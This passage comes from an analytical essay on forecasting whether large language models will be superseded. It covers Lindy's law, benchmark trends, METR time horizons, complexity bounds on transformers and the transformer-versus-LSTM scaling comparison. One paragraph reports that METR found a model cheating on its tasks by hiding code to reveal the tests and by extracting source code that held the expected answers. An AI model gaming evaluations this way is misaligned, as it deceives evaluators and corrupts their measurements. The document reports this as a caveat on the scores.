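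Alexander calculates both because sceptics disagree about where the field went wrong. LeCun thinks AGI could come from deep learning but not from LLMs, so on his view the missing step is about as big as the transformer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, thinks AGI will combine deep learning's insights with something else, which would be a bigger step. On either view, Alexander says, there is a 25% chance that the missing method arrives within three to five years. People who expect LLMs to reach AGI unaided think it will come about as soon.

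"About as long again" can also mean two things. In the formula above, the median remaining life equals the present age, but the average is infinite because a few methods would last enormously long. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, defines Lindy's law by the average. For the average remaining life to be proportional to age, very long lives must be rarer than the formula above implies. If the average equals the present age, the chance of a change within t years becomes 1 − (a/(a + t))². For the transformer, that reaches 25% after 1.4 years. Alexander's version is more cautious, but the name "Lindy's law" does not determine which version to use.

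### Testing the three-year figure

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's law for "conditions of true ignorance". Forecasters of machine learning are not quite that ignorant, because they know when several past changes of method happened. Alexander lists these steps toward modern LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots tuned with human feedback in 2022, and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024.

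If only deep learning and the transformer count as changes of method, there have been two in the 59 years since 1967, or about 0.034 a year. If changes come at random at a constant rate r, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−rt). At this rate, the chance of a change within three years is 10%, compared with Alexander's 25%, and it takes about 8.5 years to reach 25%.

Two changes are too few to fix the rate precisely, so a forecast should also allow for error in the rate. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives a formula for this. If there have been S changes in n years, the chance of at least one more within t years is 1 − (n/(n + t))^S. With two changes in 59 years, the chance of another reaches 25% after 9.1 years, so allowing for uncertainty about the rate makes little difference to the estimate.

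When the record starts at the last change and nothing has happened since, the exponent is set to one and the formula becomes Lindy's law. The same formula gives three years until the next change if the record begins in 2017 and nine if it begins in 1967. Nearly all of that difference comes from how much history is included.

| Changes counted | Rule | Years until the chance reaches 25% | Chance within 3 years |
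|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning (2024) | Lindy, age 2 | 0.7 | 60% |
| Transformer (2017) | Lindy, age 9 | 3.0 | 25% |
| Deep learning (2010) | Lindy, age 16 | 5.3 | 16% |
| Alexander's last four landmarks | Constant rate, 4 in 59 years | 4.2 | 18% |
| Backpropagation (1986), deep learning, transformer | Constant rate, 3 in 59 years | 5.7 | 14% |
| The three shifts in Jensen and colleagues, since 1956 | Constant rate, 3 in 70 years | 6.7 | 12% |
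| Deep learning and transformer | Constant rate, 2 in 59 years | 8.5 | 10% |

Every row of the table uses reasonable landmarks, but the time until a 25% chance of the next change ranges from eight months to eight and a half years. Alexander's list omits backpropagation, which developers use to train every LLM. Adding it to the last row shortens that time by almost three years.

Other rules of this kind have the same weakness. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains that the rule gives a trend that has lasted N years a 1/(N + 2) chance of breaking in the next year, and that someone must first choose the year to count from. For the transformer this gives 9%, which is close to the 10% from Lindy's law only because both calculations count from 2017.

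The choice of start date also mattered in a much more elaborate forecast. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when AGI would arrive from little more than how long people had been trying to build it. He found severe problems with applying Laplace's rule directly, so he replaced it with a family of rules that take four inputs, including the start date. His central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave chances from 1% to 18%.

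### Choosing the landmarks

A forecaster can narrow the range by using only past changes that resemble the one in question. Reasoning models are still LLMs, so the 2024 landmark and the eight-month figure based on it are irrelevant to the claim that LLMs will be replaced. The closest precedent for replacement is the arrival of transformers trained to predict text, which suggests using 2017 instead.

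Deciding how far back to go is harder. Deep learning came 43 years after the multi-layer network, the transformer came seven years after deep learning, and nine more years have passed since. The early decades had few researchers and very little computing power, so they probably make change look slower than it would be today. Dropping them leaves only one complete interval, and a rate estimated from that is not very reliable. A 10% to 25% chance of a change as large as the transformer within three years seems a fair starting point, before looking at any evidence about the present.

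Alexander's list is the wrong one for estimating the rate for coexistence, because it covers only the ancestors of LLMs. Diffusion models transformed image generation around 2020 to 2022, and in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures far better than any earlier program. Neither led to LLMs, but both would count as new and useful machine learning. A list that included such systems would have several entries in the past decade, and the rate for coexistence would be well above any rate in the table that excludes the reasoning models.

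Lindy's law has also done poorly on the transformer so far, though this is only one case. In 2021, when the transformer was four years old, the law gave even odds of a comparable change by 2025. None came, unless reasoning models count. Each year without a change moves the predicted date further into the future. That is reasonable when nothing else is known, but it means the forecast never reflects signs that a successor is close.

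### Objections and replies

The easy ideas may be gone, which would make the next method harder to find than the last. Alexander replies that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. The number of AI researchers has grown exceptionally fast, and AI systems will increasingly do research themselves. He therefore expects the next change to come even sooner than Lindy's law predicts, and treats the law's figures as an upper bound on the wait.

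This reply partly undermines his own numbers. If the time between advances is constant, the constant-rate calculation is correct, and it gives 8.5 years with his main landmarks. His figure of three years can be an upper bound only if change is speeding up, but the nine years since the transformer are already longer than the seven-year gap before it. The number of researchers has grown and this may yet speed up change, but the dates alone do not show that it has.

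Another worry is that people choose the landmarks in hindsight. In 2017 few people could have known that a translation system would matter more than that year's other designs. Jensen and colleagues say that successors are often obvious only in retrospect, once the older method's limitations have become clear. The successor to LLMs may therefore already exist, in a paper that few people have read. The forecaster would then be estimating how long people take to recognise and scale up a method, and the dates of past inventions are little help with that. Lists of landmarks also omit the methods that seemed just as promising but led nowhere, which makes the past look tidier than it was. The best safeguard is to define in advance what would count as a change, as the wordings in the previous section do.

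One objection to the brain premise is that neuroscientists have worked for decades without finding the brain's learning algorithm, so there is little reason to expect it soon. Byrnes accepts that they haven't found it, and that the dozens of theories of what the layers of the cortex do contradict one another and have produced only toy simulations. He replies that a simple idea can still take a long time to find, as many mathematical proofs do.

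AI may not need the answer in any case. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano argues that AI will probably keep succeeding even as it and neuroscience drift apart, according to The Transmitter's introduction to an interview with him (2025). His argument is a good defence of machine learning in general, but a weaker defence of Byrnes's view, because Byrnes expects the successor to share the brain's main principles, even if its inventors arrive at them independently.

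Past failure may also be a poor guide because computing is getting cheaper. One participant in the debate over Byrnes's argument estimated that matching the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000, and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years. Small groups could then run experiments at a scale that earlier researchers could not afford. Even so, this participant thought such reasons alone justified no more than about a 25% chance of a new method within ten years, which implies a much longer wait than Alexander's three to five years.

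Years can pass between the invention of a method and its use. The transformer appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022. Alexander argues that developers spent most of those five years scaling up, which they have now done, so a laboratory willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it enormous amounts of computation.

He is probably right that the lag would be shorter next time if developers were willing to bet on a new method, but that condition may not be met. Rush expected to lose his wager with Frankle largely because developers are reluctant to take that risk. A method that learned from video or physical trials would also need data that nobody has yet collected on the scale of the web.

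The lag matters a lot for any question with a deadline. The replacement question above closes at the end of 2030, four years away. With no lag, Lindy's law gives a 4/13 chance, or 31%, that a change as large as the transformer arrives in time. If turning an invention into a leading model takes two years, the invention must come by the end of 2028, and the chance falls to 2/11, or 18%. With a lag of five years, like the transformer's, only a method that already exists could meet the deadline.

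## Checking whether language models have reached a limit

Judging whether LLMs are near a limit today requires evidence from the systems themselves, because the dates of past changes cannot show this. Most of that evidence comes from tests, and a test score can stop rising for reasons unrelated to the method.

### Why scores stop rising

Errors in a test can make a model seem to have reached a limit. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch's corrected edition of June 2026, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so a model with a middling score on the old edition may have been better than it looked. The best check is to read the problems that strong models keep failing. An easier one is to look at other tests, since a real limit should show up in several of them.

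A flat score can also come from the training recipe, which is one developer's mix of model size, data and training stages. The developer can test this by changing one part of the recipe while still training the model first to predict the next token. If scores rise again, the old recipe was the limit. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on tests by the evaluation group METR, predicts a limit of this kind. It predicts that the recent fast gains will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of developers' compute, because the compute used for it could then grow only about as fast as total compute.

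A shortage of suitable data would look much the same as a limit in the models themselves. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, argue that LLMs reason in depth only in fields like mathematics and coding, where formal rules already give the material a clear structure. For other fields, they propose writing the structure down as networks of linked facts or formal logic, then using it to generate training examples for small specialised models. Those would still be language models, so if the plan worked, it would show that the data had been the limit.

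Public scores could also flatten simply because developers hold back their stronger models. Anthropic has not released its strongest systems of late 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry.

If none of these explanations holds, the remaining one is that the method has reached a limit. The most convincing sign would be several laboratories with different training recipes getting stuck at the same level on valid tests, while another method kept improving with similar resources. Nobody has shown anything like that.

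### What the trend measures show

| Measure | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 126 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
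| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, corrected edition) |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one number. It estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so a new model can be placed on the scale without taking every old test, and the index can keep rising after models score near the maximum on any one test. A point has no meaning outside the scale, but the index can show whether the pace of progress has changed.

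Progress has not slowed so far. Epoch's measure of model capability has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that each five-point rise goes with a doubling of the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. At these rates, that length would double every 3.7 to 4.3 months.

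Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November 2026 that scores on the company's own version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Commentators disagree about how much of this is new. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models' scores alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's public gain came from catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly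 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports.

Whether the pace has doubled or merely held hardly matters to the question of a limit. It is more relevant that METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. This is the most direct outside evidence anyone has, but it is weak. Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR's understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation and that METR has no confidence in the conclusion.

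METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR estimates the human time for each task, has the model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve of success against human time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks and got a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. The old tasks had given 109 days for the same period, so part of the apparent speed depends on which tasks METR includes.

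The task suite also has a ceiling, because only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few that could set an upper bound on its time horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. If the next few models all had measured horizons of 20 hours on this suite, that would be almost no evidence of a limit.

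A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always add the same difficulty for a model either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models moved through the easier range between GPT-4, in March 2023, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in December 2024. Some of the speed-up usually credited to reasoning models may come from this unevenness in the scale. If so, progress since then would be more impressive than the chart suggests.

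METR does not fit an S-shaped curve, which would level off, to its data because it has seen no slowing. It adds that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The chart is therefore not a good basis for predicting a plateau or for ruling one out.

The other two rows of the table cover tests designed to be hard for LLMs. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of grid puzzles from March 2025. Reasoning models began with single-digit percentage scores on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had passed 50% by that December. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into small game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 30.2% in July, when Claude Opus 5 achieved it.

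*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, then reported two scores for the model on 3 September. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models. The higher score matters more for the question of a limit, because it shows that most of the failures on the Standard harness came from the software around the model. Someone who had seen only the lower score could easily have mistaken a memory-management problem for a limit on reasoning.

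### The slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. The usual explanation, which Sutskever also gave in a talk that December, was a shortage of good new text.

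OpenAI had previewed o1 two months before those reports. According to Lee, o1 could do software tasks that take a person 40 minutes, while GPT-4 could do tasks that take a person four minutes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that several measures of AI capability began to improve faster at about the time reasoning models appeared, though its tests are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best.

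The sceptics were right that making the same kind of model bigger was bringing smaller gains than before, and thezvi's comparison of pretraining losses, described earlier, suggests that OpenAI's progress over the next year came from later stages of training. But they were wrong to conclude that LLMs as such had reached a limit. Even their narrower point about scaling did not hold for long. Cotra and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in early 2026, so pretraining evidently still had room to improve.

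Someone who counts reasoning models as a new method can still say the episode supports the sceptics, but on the definitions used here these models are still LLMs. The episode gives some support to Alexander's expectation that laboratories would have something ready when scaling faltered. The laboratories used an extra stage of training for the same network, which is about the easiest change a developer can make, so the episode is weak evidence of how long a change of method would take.

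In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the field had been in an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research with much bigger computers. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people do, so they can excel on tests and still make elementary mistakes in use. He later added on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

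Sutskever denies that language models have stalled, though people often cite him as evidence that they have. His view is close to the necessity claim, and rising scores can't refute it because he expects scores to rise. He also has a stake in this view, having raised money for a company that is betting on new research.

### Errors that multiply

LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that the way LLMs generate text imposes a ceiling of its own. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance that an answer of n tokens is right is then

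P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a 1,000-token answer contains no errors is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 10,000 tokens it is about one in 22,000. On this view, longer answers are nearly always worse, and long chains of thought should almost always fail.

The calculation assumes that every token has the same chance of being wrong, that errors are independent, and that no error can be corrected. All three assumptions are doubtful, and relaxing any one of them changes the result substantially.

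Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a long word. If only one token in 20 involves a real choice and the rest are certain, a 1,000-token answer has 50 places to go wrong, and its chance of being right is 0.999⁵⁰, or 95%. Errors may also cluster. At one error per 1,000 tokens, a thousand answers of this length contain about 1,000 errors, but if each faulty answer has ten errors, 900 of the answers have none. A reasoning model can also reread its work, and if it catches and fixes nine errors in ten, the chance of a right answer rises to about 90%. Where a program can check answers, five independent attempts, each with a 37% chance of being right, also give a 90% chance that at least one is right.

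Data on agents allow a rough test of the assumption of a constant, independent risk. If success depended only on length, tasks of similar length should have similar success rates. METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss and each task were run six times, as is METR's current practice, only about 3% of the tasks would have the same result every time.

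OpenAI's figures for its own research work support the same conclusion. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length would square the success rate. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Squaring that gives 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the actual rate was 35%. The same calculation for March gives 5%, but the actual rate was 13%. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so this is not a controlled experiment, but the gap is large both times.

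Failure therefore seems to depend more on what the task is than on how many steps it has. This is partly bad news for LLMs, because retrying doesn't help with the third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

LeCun is right that longer tasks fail more often. But his formula allows the error rate e to be arbitrarily small, so it sets no upper limit on the length n. The rise in METR's horizons is what we would expect if developers kept reducing the rate of uncorrected errors.

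### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Proofs are more likely to establish a hard limit, since more money and better data cannot overturn them. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main ones.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it produces each token in a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the input is. Theorists compare this with a circuit of simple logic gates. Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that must answer without first generating intermediate tokens can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, if some gates can output the majority value of their inputs.

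Suppose someone lines up five different cups and repeatedly swaps pairs of them. A person would work out the final order by following the swaps one at a time. Theorists think no circuit of fixed depth can find the final order for arbitrarily long lists of swaps. If they are right, neither can a transformer that has to answer in a single pass. Their view is still a conjecture because nobody has proved that TC⁰, the class of problems such circuits can solve, is smaller than NC¹, the next class up, which contains the cup problem.

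The bound concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a large enough network might still handle every list of swaps that anyone would give it. A circuit of fixed depth can add multi-digit numbers by working out all the carries in parallel, so the bound doesn't support Yuan and colleagues' claim that such transformers cannot add them.

A chain of thought removes the main restriction. The model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, read it back and apply the next swap, so the number of sequential steps grows with the number of tokens it writes. Yuan and colleagues collect several results on how much this helps. A chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length helps a little. A chain that grows in proportion to the input is enough for any problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve, including the cups. With a chain of T steps, a transformer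 of fixed depth can simulate any circuit of T gates, and with no limit on the chain's length it can in principle compute anything a computer can.

So the proofs show that getting past the circuit bound requires generating more tokens. This can be a serious constraint, since each token takes time and costs money, and the context window is finite. The positive results also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Training may fail to find them, which is a more plausible limit than the circuit bound.

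A second family of results concerns exactness. Neural networks compute smooth functions, whereas arithmetic and logic have sharp jumps, as when adding 1 to 999 changes every digit. Yuan and colleagues bound the error after k steps by Lᵏε, where ε is the error of one step and L is greater than 1. With L = 2, ten steps could multiply an error by about 1,000, though this is an upper bound and the actual error may be smaller. Writing out intermediate results also helps, because tokens are discrete. If the network computes something close to 7 and writes "7", this removes the small error.

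According to the survey, this difficulty affects neural networks trained on examples in general, not just transformers. That matters more for forecasting a successor method than the bound itself, because a weakness that most of the candidates share is no reason to expect them to overtake LLMs.

Yuan and colleagues also attribute low test scores, such as GPT-5.2 Pro's 29.2% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, to the intrinsic difficulty of such reasoning. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected edition and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The theorems had not changed between the two results, so they cannot have caused the earlier low score.

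### Work that a program cannot score

All four measures in the table rely mostly on tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

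Evidence from outside METR is similar. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, with a budget of thousands of dollars for model use. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, but the judges were very well qualified because they had worked on the same questions themselves.

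Naam read OpenAI's figures on everyday research work for January to July 2026 as flat, but OpenAI's longer series, published in November with a revised method, shows improvement. Success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved, which could bias the trend in either direction.

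The level is still low and very uneven. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Over the six months before September, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

LLMs look worst when tasks demand high reliability. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and that Google's reach it only on tasks of about nine minutes. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra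 on 17 November. According to the company, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model answered 62.5% of the questions on a test with real spreadsheets and reports correctly in all five attempts.

Cheating makes even the checkable scores harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends heavily on how it counts these runs. Counting them as successes would hide any limit, but counting them as failures might hide an ability, because the model could perhaps have done the tasks without cheating.

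Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's time horizons are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace many workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic because they are scored automatically, involve no other people and carry few penalties for mistakes. He also objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. These are strong objections to treating a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of work in a real job. They are weaker objections to the trend, because if the human times were all too long by the same factor, the doubling time would be unchanged.

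Poor results on open-ended work could still be the first sign of a real limit, but they could equally reflect the training recipe. Reinforcement learning needs something to reward, and nobody has an easy, reliable way to score research questions. Telling these explanations apart requires tracking results on such tasks over time, and METR's November results are only a starting point. If models improve on them over the next year or two about as much as they did on coding, the recipe is the better explanation. If they don't improve while coding scores climb and developers try several kinds of reward, the case for a limit of the method becomes much stronger.

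A forecaster who wants to ask what happens after a stall has to define one first. Recent rates suggest a wording:

> Before the end of 2029, will there be an 18-month period in which the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by less than seven points while the compute used in the largest training run at least doubles?

Seven points is a third of the gain that the recent pace would produce. The condition on compute keeps a voluntary pause from counting as a stall. The score should include unreleased models that outside evaluators have tested. Because the index leans towards checkable tasks, it could keep rising even if LLMs made no progress on judgement. Anyone mainly interested in judgement would need a second measure, such as the share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks that agents finish without help.

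## Comparing a new architecture with the transformer

Several existing designs could replace the transformer if it were the cause of a stall in progress. Most papers that introduce these designs report that they beat a transformer at something, usually in a small experiment. The advantage may not hold in a model thousands of times larger, and the transformer's history shows how misleading small experiments can be.

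### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new algorithm is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an old one's performance. If the old algorithm needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is 3. "Algorithm" here covers the architecture and the rest of the training recipe.

The gain from a new algorithm can depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old one with compute C.

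An invented example shows why this matters. The gap is the loss minus its floor, and C is compute, measured in multiples of a small test run. The old method's gap is 4 × C^(−0.06). Method P always needs a third of the old method's compute to reach the same loss, so its gap is 4 × (3C)^(−0.06). Method Q's gap is 4.23 × C^(−0.08). On a graph with logarithmic axes, P's line runs parallel to the old one and slightly below it. Q's line starts higher than both but falls more steeply, so it eventually crosses them.

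In general, if the old gap is a × C^(−α) and the new one is b × C^(−β), then

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

The gain is constant if the two exponents are equal, because the power of C is then zero, and it keeps growing with compute if the new method has the larger exponent.

| Old method's compute | Gain from P | Gain from Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 million | 3 | 50 |

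A researcher who could run only the small test would adopt P and drop Q, because Q needs twice the old method's compute at that size. But Q's gain becomes larger than P's once the old method's compute reaches about 1,300 times that of the small test.

### How the transformer pulled away from the LSTM

The LSTM, the usual recurrent network before the transformer, uses gates to control what its running summary keeps. In 2024 Ho and others estimated that better algorithms had made language-model pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which algorithms were responsible.

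They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component to measure its contribution. Starting from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they swapped in older components one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Moving normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range, to an earlier point in each layer reduced the compute needed the most, by a factor of 1.87. The newer optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding each token's position by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17.

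These gains overlapped. Multiplying separate estimates gave a combined factor of 3.55 for four changes made since 2017, but reverting all four at once showed a factor of only 1.33. The whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer was worth a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 from multiplying the separate estimates. Even with other people's estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenisation included, the total at this scale was about 76, far below 22,000.

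Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, separately for each family of models. The gap above the floor shrank as C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer and as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. For a transformer with 2017-style components, it shrank as C^(−0.089), so the refinements since then had barely changed the exponent.

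The transformer's gain over the LSTM rose from 7.9 at a loss 3.4 above the floor to 29 at a loss 2.5 above it. The formula accounts for this rise. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.28, or about 1.9, where the exponent is 1 − 0.067/0.093. An LSTM needs roughly 100 times as much compute to get from the first loss to the second, so the gain is multiplied by about 1.9², which takes it from 7.9 to about 29.

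Extending the lines gives a gain of about 77 at the 2017 level of compute and 352 at the 2023 level, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The second figure applies if developers divide compute between model size and data as Kaplan and others advised in 2020, which puts too little into data. Following the 2022 correction by Hoffmann and others would multiply the gain by another 3.7, to about 1,300. Smaller improvements raise the total to 3,360, but the estimate by Ho and others is still 6.5 times as large.

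The result depends heavily on extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiment took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, assuming six operations per parameter per token, so the 2023 figures extend the lines by a factor of about 65,000. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total would be 485 instead of 3,360, and if it were 25% larger, the total would be 35,860. An earlier version of the paper gave 91 instead of 77 for 2017, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Nobody has studied how best to scale LSTMs as thoroughly as they have for transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that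 transformers also scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech.

### What this implies about a successor

A successor that improves faster with scale could look mediocre in every test that a university can afford. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms, like Q, make small models worse and large ones better. These possibilities give some support to Byrnes, who expects the successor to look unimpressive until shortly before it overtakes everything else. But the transformer was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at the smallest scale that Gundlach and colleagues compared, so a small test would have shown its advantage, though it would have underestimated it.

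Forethought argues that more compute makes it easier to find improvements whose advantage appears only at larger scales. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that somebody would soon notice. Leading laboratories can run tests far larger than any from 2017, and they would probably see a method improve steeply with scale before academics did. If a shortage of chips or power stopped compute from growing, researchers would be less likely to find such methods.

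On a logarithmic scale, the step from the LSTM to the transformer makes up 72% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues account for at 2023 compute. They infer that future progress may likewise depend on new architectures instead of refinements. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on a single transition, and their study leaves out reasoning models, which later made LLMs much more capable. Forethought also thinks they underrate one refinement, mixtures of experts. They assign it a constant gain of 2, while two other studies found gains that grow with compute, one reporting 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other 20 at 10²⁰. Such estimates are still unsettled, since those two studies also disagree badly with each other.

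### How comparisons go wrong

A new architecture can look better than it is when compared with a badly tuned older one. LSTM training usually included dropout, which randomly switches off units. Gundlach and colleagues found that removing dropout lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted curve, achieving the same improvement with more compute would take roughly eight times as much, which is about the transformer's entire advantage at that scale. Using dropout in the comparison could therefore have doubled the apparent progress on a logarithmic scale.

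The baseline can also be too old. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2, with no yearly improvement. A proposed successor now has to beat the best current transformer, because beating the 2017 version proves very little.

Testing at a single scale can overstate or understate a new architecture's advantage. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a low-overhead way to pass information between layers that improved small models, but the improvement shrank when the models were larger or trained for longer. In its main comparison, of models with 350 million parameters, a hybrid design had the lowest loss and a purely recurrent one trained fastest, but the ranking depended on the optimiser as well as the architecture.

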